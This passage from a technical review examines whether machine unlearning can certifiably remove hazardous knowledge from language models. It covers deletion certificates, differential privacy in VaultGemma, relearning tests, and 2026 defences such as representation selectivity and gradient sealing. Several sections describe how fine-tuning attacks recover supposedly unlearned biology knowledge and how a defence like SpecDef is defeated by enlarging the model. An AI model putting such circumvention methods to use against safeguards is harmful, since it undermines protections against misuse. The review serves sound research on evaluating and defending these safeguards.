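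The second paper also offers a definition that a future proof might use. Let S be the forget set and S_full the set of all training examples that carry the concept. Untraining aims for the model that would result from training without S, and unlearning aims for the one that would result from training without S_full. If S contains every example that carries the concept, these targets are the same, and a deletion certificate would also certify that the concept was unlearned.

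Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, however, that S does not determine the concept if it is only a sample. Suppose the forget set is five papers on one virus. The concept behind them could be that virus, virology or the whole of biology. Each choice gives a different reference model, and one unlearned model cannot be close to all of them. Somebody therefore has to choose the concept's boundary before anyone can prove that a model has unlearned it. This is much of what Yoon and colleagues mean by calling the goal policy-defined.

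The mismatch can be even greater in work on language models, where researchers usually start from a model that another organisation trained. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the forget set may then never have been in the training data. In that case the reference model is the original model, and a correct deletion procedure would leave the model unchanged.

### Why the reference model may still have the knowledge

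A developer cannot list every document that carries the knowledge, because concepts are spread over many data points "in complex and non-obvious ways" (*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, 2025). Even exact wording is hard to remove from a model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages the models could complete word for word (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them.

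Some of the deleted passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some survived in shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as counting sequences. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, found that many memorised documents were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different versions. The 40% figure may therefore overstate the problem for ordinary prose. But even the stricter filter is too weak to remove knowledge, because two documents can teach the same fact without sharing a phrase.

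Figures in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that leaving a document out of training may make little difference to what a model knows. Ramesh and colleagues asked GPT-J, a language model whose training data end in 2020, to write encyclopedia articles on 231 scientific topics that got Wikipedia pages only later. An automatic checker found that the real pages supported 52.1% of the model's claims. Fine-tuning the model on those pages raised the figure only to 56.1%. Part of the 52.1% reflects claims too general to be wrong, since the model scored 32.9% even on articles about AI, most of which covered products that did not exist when its training data ended. But its much higher score on science suggests that it had learned a good deal about those topics from other text.

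Dual-use text raises a different problem, which better searching would not solve. Every training document must go in either the forget set or the retain set, but some documents serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, from which a person could in principle work out the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting all of it would severely damage the model for ordinary use, but keeping it would preserve knowledge that could lead to those formulas. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forgetting" bomb-making should cover only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, a question that the documents alone can't answer. Barez and colleagues add that deletion can itself make a model less safe, because a model with no detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them.

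The retained science may also let a model infer what the developer deleted. Barez and colleagues argue that a model could rebuild chemical or cybersecurity capabilities by recombining harmless knowledge. They offer no experiment of their own to show how often this happens, and the frequency probably depends on the model. A reference model depends on its training procedure as well as its data, so a small model might fail to make an inference that a larger one makes easily from the same documents. If so, the claim that the reference model lacks the knowledge could become false in the next generation of models, even if the forget set stays the same.

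Bogen and colleagues also point out that users can supply the missing information themselves. A user who already has a recipe can paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain the difficult parts. If the reference model could explain the recipe equally well, the certificate holds even though the user gets help.

### How the bounds weaken as documents add up

A developer might try to meet these difficulties by deleting far more documents. The cost shows up in the proof that the two models are close. Let P₀ be the distribution of models that training on all the data produces, and Pₖ the distribution after the developer takes out k documents. If training is ρ-TV-stable, each single removal moves the distribution by at most ρ. The triangle inequality, which limits the length of a journey to the sum of its stages, then gives

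TV(P₀, Pₖ) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁) + TV(P₁, P₂) + … + TV(Pₖ₋₁, Pₖ) ≤ kρ.

With ρ = 0.001, the total variation distance is at most 0.1 for 100 documents. If the reference model has a dangerous ability in 1% of runs, the original model has it in at most 11%. For 1,000 documents the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance can never exceed 1.

This applies to a developer who relies on stability alone and keeps the old model. Ullah and colleagues' procedure stays exact, but for a large forget set it may save little computation over retraining from scratch. Differential privacy's guarantee weakens quickly as the forget set grows. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records in the simplest case, where δ = 0. The guarantee limits how much the records can change the probability of any outcome to a factor of e^ε, so with ε = 0.1 for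 one record, the limit rises from 1.105 for one record to about 22,000 for a hundred.

A better proof could not fully remove this weakening, because a useful model has to learn from its data. Suppose a model acquires the hazardous knowledge in 90% of runs when trained on all the data, and in 1% of runs when trained without any document on the subject. The two distributions of trained models are then at least 0.89 apart. If each document can account for at most 0.001 of that difference, the knowledge must come from at least 890 documents. Stable training therefore prevents a model from depending heavily on any one document, but still lets it learn from a thousand documents that teach the same thing.

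### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model of this kind with one billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy on the 13-trillion-token data set it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The training procedure limits the size of the gradient from each example and adds random noise to every update. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In September 2026 Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of a model pre-trained with differential privacy.

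Sinha and McKenna (2025) explained what the guarantee means in practice in *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog. If a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", because its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model never trained on that sequence. But if many sequences contain information relevant to a fact, the model will generally be able to provide that information.

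VaultGemma's guarantee weakens quickly as more training sequences contain the same text. Suppose a model that never saw the relevant text would have some ability in 1% of runs. If one sequence contains the text, the guarantee allows at most about 7.4%. The limit rises to about 55% with two sequences and above 99% with three. The guarantee may not protect a whole document, because the training pipeline can split a long document into several sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the technical report treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit.

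VaultGemma already satisfies a deletion certificate for any single sequence, but it has general knowledge. It scored 51.8% on a test of easy school science questions, while a comparable model without differential privacy scored 71.3%. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply that VaultGemma knows no biology.

Memorisation tests show the same dependence on repetition. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no case where it reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice the size and lacks the guarantee. The two results are compatible because the guarantee applies to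 each sequence and is weakest for text that recurs. Google's training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can check how often those passages appear in it.

Some evidence points the other way, because differential privacy does keep out some knowledge. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, against 39.8% for its comparison model. In Ramesh and colleagues' test on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data. VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the test's articles.

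Ramesh and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained an existing language model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances in each pass. With ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total. These thresholds probably do not apply to VaultGemma, because its training averaged each update over about half a million sequences, which reduced the effect of the noise. But the experiment shows that strict privacy can stop a model from learning even a repeated fact.

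If the dangerous part of a subject were a detail that occurs in only one or two training sequences, training with differential privacy could plausibly keep the model from learning it, without anyone having to find those sequences first. The model would also miss every harmless fact that is equally rare. The guarantee offers no such protection against knowledge that appears in textbooks and hundreds of papers.

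### Choosing a better forget set

Defenders of certificates can reply that these objections apply only to carelessly chosen forget sets. If a developer deletes enough of the right documents, the reference model plausibly lacks the knowledge, and a certificate then extends that conclusion to the unlearned model. This reasoning is valid, and the conclusion would also cover jailbreaks and further training. But an incomplete forget set is risky. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which deletion methods failed badly when researchers had identified only some of the corrupted examples.

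Some theorists are working on how to choose the documents. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, who are also among the people behind *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start from two probability distributions over data, p₁ for the material to forget and p₂ for the material to keep. They look for an edited distribution p that satisfies

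KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly p accounts for data drawn from the other distribution. The edited data should account poorly for the unwanted material and well for the rest. (This ε is a tolerance for damage to the wanted material and has nothing to do with the ε of a certificate.)

The divergence KL(p₁ ‖ p) depends on proportions, but what a model learns also depends on the absolute quantity of data. Suppose 1% of a training set is about virology and none of the other documents overlap with it. The divergence is then −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Deleting nine-tenths of the virology raises it to about 6.9, an apparent improvement, but virology still makes up about 0.1% of the data. In a data set the size of VaultGemma's, that is 13 billion tokens, from which a model could learn a great deal of virology.

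*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) reframes the idea as a hypothesis-testing problem: which samples, and how many, should a developer remove to erase the statistical trace of a subject? The paper presents this as a complement to certificates, which "typically assume the forget set is already specified". It extends earlier results for one-dimensional Gaussian distributions to higher dimensions and some other well-behaved families. Real text about biology doesn't fit any of these distributions neatly, and someone still has to decide what counts as hazardous in order to supply p₁.

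The larger difficulty is that satisfying one premise makes the other harder to satisfy. With a forget set of 100 documents, the bound on closeness is useful, but hardly anyone would believe that a model could learn nothing about the subject from the remaining data. Enlarging the forget set to 100,000 documents makes that more believable, but the bound from stability alone becomes too loose to guarantee anything, and an exact procedure may have to retrain almost from the beginning.

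To find out whether the reference model lacks the knowledge, researchers must filter the data, train a model on what remains, and test it. A developer who did this at full size would already have the reference model and would not need to unlearn anything. Yoon and colleagues therefore allow stand-ins, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the unwanted data entered training, provided that researchers state what the stand-in does and does not represent. A small model's lack of knowledge is good evidence about a large one only if the large one cannot infer more from the same text.

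## The case for judging unlearning by relearning tests

Some researchers judge unlearning with *relearning tests*, in which they train the unlearned model further and measure how easily the targeted knowledge returns. If a little training restores it, they conclude that the developer had only suppressed it. On this view, ordinary questioning can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave the argument its present form. They distrusted prompting as a test of unlearning because nobody can try every jailbreak, and one may succeed where others have failed. They also rejected tests of whether a particular document was in the training data, because preventing misuse depends on what the model knows. A deletion certificate addresses much the same question as those tests.

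### Training on some facts and testing on others

The obvious relearning test trains the model on the removed facts and then asks about them, but a model that answers correctly may have learned the facts afresh. Counting the training steps helps only if one knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. A reference model trained only on the retained data can supply that baseline. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gave such a model and several unlearned models the same further training. The reference model could reproduce little of the forgotten text at any point, and the best unlearned model could reproduce about as little. Developers rarely have a reference model for hazardous knowledge.

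Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing the model on facts left out of the further training. Suppose a man claims to have forgotten twenty telephone numbers. If a friend reminds him of sixteen and he then recites the other four, he had not forgotten those four, because nobody can work out a telephone number from sixteen others.

Their definition of removal makes the idea exact. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, treated as random, and let U(θ) be the model's weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

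I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in the other year, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

A deletion certificate would nearly imply this if the developer's forget set could include every document that reveals the answer. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, someone who examined the weights could then name the right year at most about 55% of the time.

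The researcher randomly splits a set of independent facts into two groups, T and V, and the developer makes the model unlearn both. The researcher then trains the unlearned model on T and asks it about V. If it answers correctly, the answers must have been in the weights, since neither T nor the rest of the training data could have supplied them. Training on T can bring back V because the developer treated both groups alike, so undoing the suppression of one tends to undo it for the other.

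Deeb and Roger wanted an unlearning method that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

max over all attacks of the expected accuracy on V,

where an attack is anything a person could do with the unlearned weights and the facts in T. A real test tries only a few attacks, so the accuracy it finds is a lower bound on this maximum. If V comes back, the developer has failed. If V does not come back, either the knowledge has gone or the attack was too weak. A certificate works from the other side, by limiting every attack at once relative to the reference model.

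### What Deeb and Roger found

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and used four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first asked for the years of major twentieth-century events. For the second, they drew on MMLU and assigned whole subject areas to T or V so that the two would share little. The third was WMDP, from which they removed questions that overlapped or tested skill instead of knowledge. The fourth was about invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

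Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check whether T and V were independent. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so T revealed almost nothing about V. They could not run this check on real facts without a model that lacked them, so independence for those facts depends on how well they chose the questions. It is more doubtful for WMDP, where two questions may draw on the same biology, than for the dates of unrelated events.

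The experiment tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. The first two sharply lowered accuracy on the real facts. But after retraining on T, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too matters because practice with the question format can also raise scores.

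The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes points that guessing would earn. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery of 88% means a score of about 56%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance falls from 39 points to 31. About 80% of the original margin remains, which is still most of the knowledge.

When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the forgotten dates still came back. This suggests that the methods did not fail just because they also had to protect the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger also built a model that certainly held the facts, by storing the birthdays in one half of its layers and applying unlearning only to the other half. Its accuracy dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge in a model known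 to contain it.

The invented birthdays were harder to recover, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. This may be because facts added by brief fine-tuning leave a shallower trace than facts learned in the original training. Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts, which may make their methods look more robust than they would be on real knowledge.

Deeb and Roger acknowledged that their test "does not guarantee that information is removed from the weights". If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not help recover the rest. The test also does not cover skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues likewise concluded that unlearning mostly obscured hazardous knowledge instead of erasing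 it.

### The published methods in 2026

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten published defences on WMDP's biology questions. Nine of them modify a model after training:

- RMU, and RR, which also redirects the model's internal representations;
- NPO and two variants of it, SimNPO and NPO-SAM;
- GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained data;
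- ELM, which aims to erase whole concepts;
- RepNoise and TAR, whose designers meant them to withstand further training.

The tenth was a model trained on filtered text.

The nine modified models, all versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, initially scored between 20% and 34%. Rosati and colleagues retrained each under five conditions, and every model passed 60% in at least some of them. The filtered model also passed 60%, though it took longer. TAR stayed at 31% in one condition but passed 60% in the other four, so a single test can be misleading.

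This experiment does not separate old knowledge from new as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's did. A Llama model that had undergone no unlearning started at 48% and also needed further training to pass 60%. Some of the rise in the other models may therefore come from new learning or from practice with the questions. The experiment does show that none of the ten defences stopped a determined user from getting a model that answers the questions.

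### Can a developer guarantee that relearning is slow?

If developers cannot prevent relearning, they might at least make it slow. The theory of optimisation offers a way to reason about speed. Let w₀ be the released weights, w\* the weights at which the attacker's training would end, and wₜ the weights after t steps. If the loss is bowl-shaped, gradient descent with a suitable step size satisfies

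‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w₀ − w\*‖².

Here κ, the *condition number*, is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its gentlest. The bound halves about every seven steps when κ is 10, and about every 700 when κ is 1,000. This suggests reshaping a model so that κ is large for harmful training data.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* objects that the inequality is only an upper bound, so the weights may approach w\* much faster than it implies. A defender needs a lower bound on how much loss remains. The paper derives one that depends on the size of the gradients as well as on κ, so a model with a large κ can still relearn fast if harmful data produce large gradients from the start. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training that uses all the data at every step, whereas real fine-tuning uses small random batches on a loss that is not bowl-shaped.

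Rosati and colleagues focused only on the steepest curvature of the loss. Their method, SpecDef, changes a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but the loss curves far more sharply. Ordinary training then either takes steps too small to have any effect or breaks the model. When they applied SpecDef to an unlearned Llama model at sufficient strength, standard fine-tuning wrecked the model before it could relearn the biology. SpecDef also blocked harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people want open weights.

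An attacker who understands this protection can provably defeat it by enlarging the model, which restores normal training speed. The resources needed grow only in proportion to the added size. The defender is at a disadvantage, because doubling the resources the attacker needs requires roughly squaring the distortion. In one experiment with a small model, the attacker had to make it between four and ten times as large. That would deter casual users but not a well-funded group.

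The result covers a broad class of methods, under standard assumptions about how networks are built. Rosati and colleagues concluded that controlling the speed of training cannot provide a security guarantee for open-weight models, though it can help where there is no adversary, for instance by preventing people from accidentally removing safeguards. The theorem leaves open whether a method could succeed by removing knowledge.

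A deletion certificate also covers further training, so a strict one would ensure that the unlearned model relearned hazardous knowledge almost no faster than the reference model. It would not ensure that relearning was slow in absolute terms.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Several groups responded in 2026 with methods designed for this test. Two of these methods are based on the same diagnosis. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation (the *dominant components*) carry content common to many kinds of text. Conventional unlearning mostly changes the model along these directions, and further training on related text reverses the change because it also moves the model along them.

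Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) measured the overlap on Llama 3.1 in *RepSelect*. Relearning made 34% of its change within the main directions they analysed in the top fifty. The share was between 33% and 41% for four existing unlearning methods and about 6% for their own method, representation selectivity, which damps the dominant directions before it changes the weights.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a similar idea in Minor Component Unlearning, which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They also offered a theory of why this should help. If σ² is the variance along a direction and the attacker trains for T steps, the share of the unlearning that relearning reverses in that direction is about

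1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The same formula implies that a hundred times as much training would reverse 90% of that too. Xiao and colleagues add an argument that an attacker could not reliably rebuild the minor directions even with unlimited training, but their analysis treats training as approximately linear.

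The other two methods try to make the model hard to train on the forbidden subject. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* develops a form of *immunisation* that raises κ and also places the model on a plateau, where harmful data produce only small gradients. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a disposable copy of the model to find which internal gates respond most to the subject. They then pushed those gates in the real model towards a range where they pass on little gradient. They also want to stop a model from acquiring knowledge it never had, which goes beyond unlearning.

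All four papers report results on WMDP biology:

| Method | Model | Amount of relearning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation selectivity | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 passes through separate facts | Probability of the right answer rose from 0.017 to 0.033 |
| Minor components, best combination | Llama 3.1 8B | Training on four-fifths of the facts | Accuracy on the rest rose from 22.8% to 26.4% |
| Immunisation, added to NPO | Zephyr-7B | 3 passes, or 60 examples | Accuracy stayed at 26% after 3 passes and was 36% with 60 examples |
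| Gradient sealing | Zephyr-7B | 150 updates | Accuracy was 34.1% near the end, against 65.4% with no defence |

These results are much better than those Deeb and Roger obtained with 2024 methods. The first two are especially informative because the retraining left out the facts in the final test, as in Deeb and Roger's design. Sondej and colleagues also tested two other models, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and five kinds of material. In all fifteen combinations of model and material, representation selectivity lowered the probability of the unwanted answer after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods did.

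That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU hardly unlearned the biology. Unlearning with representation selectivity also lasted less well for bad habits than for facts. On Llama, the probability of responses that encourage animal cruelty fell to 0.128 after unlearning and rose again to 0.178 after relearning.

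Adding the minor-components technique alone to a basic unlearning loss barely changed the outcome, and relearning still raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29.1% to 57.5%. Most of the combined method's improvement came from an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which held accuracy after relearning to 29.7% with the same basic loss. Adding minor components to CIR lowered that to 26.4%. The addition made more difference on the cybersecurity questions, where it lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%.

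Immunisation was compared with NPO alone, whose accuracy rose to 51% after three passes and to 63% with 60 examples. Gradient sealing had less of an advantage, because the older methods also held up. Models treated with plain RMU and NPO scored 34.8% and 36.4% in the same experiment. On a separate test with invented facts that the model had never learned, sealing did little for the largest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. When the defender and the attacker used different facts about the same invented people, the attacker's best score was 98.4% with the defence and 98.5% without it.

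### Resistance to a stated effort

RMU did well in the gradient-sealing experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Deeb and Roger had retrained an RMU version of the same base model, Zephyr-7B, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The discrepancy may come partly from how each group applied RMU, but the retraining also differed in material and extent, and a score after relearning depends on the test as well as the model.

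*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) put unlearned models through three relearning tests that used different mixtures of forgotten and retained data. A model could appear robust when the attacker had only retained data, yet relearn most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had some of the forgotten data. Some variants of the relearning training recovered nothing from any model, so a developer who happened to choose one would have reported success even if the unlearning was bad.

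Researchers differ in how much they claim from such tests. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies the same amount of relearning to every model and claims only to rank the methods, noting that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. *BLADE* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and reports that both this method and a leading rival "suffer" when someone retrains the model on the forget set. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* says its method slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

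A separate experiment in the paper supports this. An immunised Llama 2 model was trained on harmful instructions alone, and it then gave harmful answers 1% of the time after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. An evaluator who stopped at 5 passes would have seen almost complete protection. A relearning test shows only that a model withstood a specific amount and kind of training. It puts no limit on what more training, or another kind, would recover. Extrapolating from early results is also unsafe, because the rate after 5 passes gives no indication of the rate after 20.

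A stronger test would let the attacker adapt to the defence. Sondej and colleagues designed an attack that exploits knowledge of how representation selectivity works. It recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, raising the probability of the right biology answer to 0.023 instead of 0.033. They concluded that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage. However, the result may show only that this attack was a poor one, and they invite other researchers to devise more. Xiao and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, and they warn against over-trusting unlearning "as a complete safety guarantee".

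No independent retests of these four methods seem to have appeared yet, and the papers on gradient sealing and immunisation date only from September and November 2026. The closest is Xiao and colleagues' work with CIR, which two of the people behind representation selectivity had proposed in 2025. Xiao's group found that CIR gave substantial but incomplete protection. The record of earlier defences is a reason for caution. RepNoise was built to resist fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger overcame it by searching more widely for an effective way to retrain the model, and in 2026 both RepNoise and TAR failed Rosati and colleagues' tests.

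## Whether the proofs reach language models

A certificate would cover further training of any length, unlike a relearning test. But most published proofs are about much simpler models, such as linear classifiers, and rely on properties that language models lack.

### What the early proofs assume

Even a network with only two weights lacks these properties. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and has to learn to return 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

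L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

This loss is not convex. It is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at (0, 0), halfway between them, and a convex loss cannot rise between two of its lowest points. It also has no unique minimum, because every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Its curvature has no upper limit either, since the curvature in the direction of a is 2b², which grows without limit as b does. Language models multiply weights together through dozens of layers, so they have the same problems on a much larger scale. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, calls non-convexity "a key barrier".

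The early proofs need these properties to predict where retraining would have ended up. The Newton step of Guo and colleagues, for example, jumps from the trained weights to roughly where the loss on the remaining data is lowest. In the two-weight network, a Newton step from a = b = 0.1 lands almost exactly on (0, 0), and the loss rises from 0.98 to 1. Newton's method heads for any point where the gradient is zero, even if that point is not a minimum. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a repair, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

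w⁻ = w\* − (H + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the retained data and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 3, the same step lowers the loss to about 0.84. But λ has to exceed the strongest downward curvature, which is 1.94 here and which nobody knows for a large network. With seven billion weights, the Hessian H would have about 49 billion billion entries.

Proofs for noisy gradient descent have a similar problem. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, most earlier methods for non-convex models require the developer to know the limit on the loss's curvature, and one of them needs noise that grows exponentially with that limit. *WARP* (2025) calculates an ε for deep image networks but states that "none of the formal conditions" for a certificate hold, so its ε only describes how much noise it used. One unmet condition is that the developer trained the original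 model with the same noisy procedure, which few developers of language models do.

Even in a convex problem, a proof can give a useless guarantee if training stops too early. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) calculated the guarantee that a Newton step gives for ridge regression, which is least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. After 1,000 training steps, ε was about 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The guarantee became competitive only after about 5,000 steps, when training was near the minimum. Developers of language models usually stop training well before it reaches any minimum.

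### Clipping and noise in place of assumptions

In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues found a way to do without assumptions about the loss. They first clip the trained model's weights: if the weight vector is longer than a limit C₀, they shrink it to that length. They then fine-tune on the retain set with noise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γ(clip(gₜ) + λwₜ) + noise.

Here gₜ is the gradient on the retained data, clipped to length C₁, and γ is the learning rate. λ now sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. The noise is Gaussian and affects every weight. After enough noisy steps, the algorithm switches to ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data. The guarantee still holds because this fine-tuning is post-processing.

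This works for any loss because clipping limits how far apart two runs can drift. The early proofs used convexity and smoothness for that. Suppose the developer runs the procedure on two models, one trained on all the data and one trained without the forget set. However the developer trained them, they are at most 2C₀ apart after the first clipping, and the clipped gradients can push them apart by at most 2γC₁ at each later step. The noise then hides the remaining gap. As in Sekhari and colleagues' definition, the reference model is the second model after the same noisy treatment.

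Without weight decay, T noisy steps achieve (ε, δ)-unlearning if the variance of the noise on each weight at each step is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The best number of steps is C₀/(γC₁). Beyond that, the extra room for drift outweighs the benefit of more noise. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, the best number is 200. Each step then needs about a seventh of the noise required when adding it all at once, but the total over all 200 steps is about twice as large. Another version clips the whole weight vector at every step and needs only about a dozen noisy steps when δ = 0.00001.

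Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on a network of about 4,000 parameters for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on one of about 20,000 parameters for CIFAR-10. They set ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 and deleted a random 10% of the training images. Every run met the guarantee within 100 noisy steps. In the CIFAR-10 run that they describe most fully, 30 noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero. Fine-tuning then restored accuracy and overtook retraining from scratch after about one epoch (one pass through the data).

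These are the numbers of epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. The output perturbation baseline adds all the noise at once.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The two new methods saved up to half the work at low accuracy and 20% to 23% at the highest accuracy in the comparison. But 50% accuracy is poor on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks of moderate size get well above 80%.

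The noisy steps may have given the model a head start simply by producing a better starting point for training than the usual random one. Koloskova and colleagues thought that the head start came from useful information that survived from the original model, but the settings of their 30-step run make this doubtful. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halves every weight at each step, so after 30 steps only about a billionth of each original weight is left, under far larger noise.

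Dolgova and Stich give a general reason to suspect this in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. Because the proof relies on clipping, it covers any starting model, even one with random weights. Let U be the unlearning procedure, x the trained model and x₀ a random one. Then

P[U(x₀) performs badly] ≤ e^ε · P[U(x) performs badly] + 2δ.

If unlearning the trained model gives a poor result in 1% of runs, then with ε = 1 applying the same procedure to random weights gives a poor result in at most about 2.7%. A developer could therefore skip the original training and do almost as well. So a method with this kind of guarantee cannot be both reliably accurate and much faster than the fastest way of retraining. The savings in the table are compatible with this argument if ordinary retraining was not the fastest way. They would then be evidence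 of a better training recipe, which is little help to a language-model developer who wants to avoid training twice.

### Certifying only the last layers

Koloskova and colleagues also certified a larger model by applying unlearning to only a small part of it. They replaced the last layer of ResNet-18, an image network already trained on public pictures, with three new layers. They froze the rest of the network and changed only the new layers, both when training on the data that might later need deleting and when unlearning it. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen layers were never trained on the deleted images.

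The gain over retraining was small. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in nine epochs, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34.

Differentially private training did much worse. It was slower on CIFAR-10 and never got above 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 50 epochs, even though Koloskova and colleagues held it to a much weaker guarantee, ε = 50. Private training's guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, so it would have to protect each image at about ε = 0.0002 to cover any 5,000 images at ε = 1.

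Freezing most of the model is a good solution when the data to delete was added late in training. But language models mostly learn biology and programming in pre-training, so unlearning hazardous knowledge requires changing the part of the model that a developer would want to freeze.

### How the noise grows with the model

Koloskova and colleagues name the "curse of dimensionality" as a limit on their method, and their output-perturbation baseline shows how severe it can be. This baseline clips the weight vector to length C₀ and then adds Gaussian noise to every weight once, with standard deviation

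σ = C₀ · √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7C₀, so the noise on each weight is typically almost ten times the limit on the length of the whole weight vector. The noise has to cover every direction because the trace of the forget set could lie in any of them. Across d weights, the total length of the noise is about σ√d, which is about 1,370C₀ for the network with 20,000 parameters and 810,000C₀ for a language model with seven billion.

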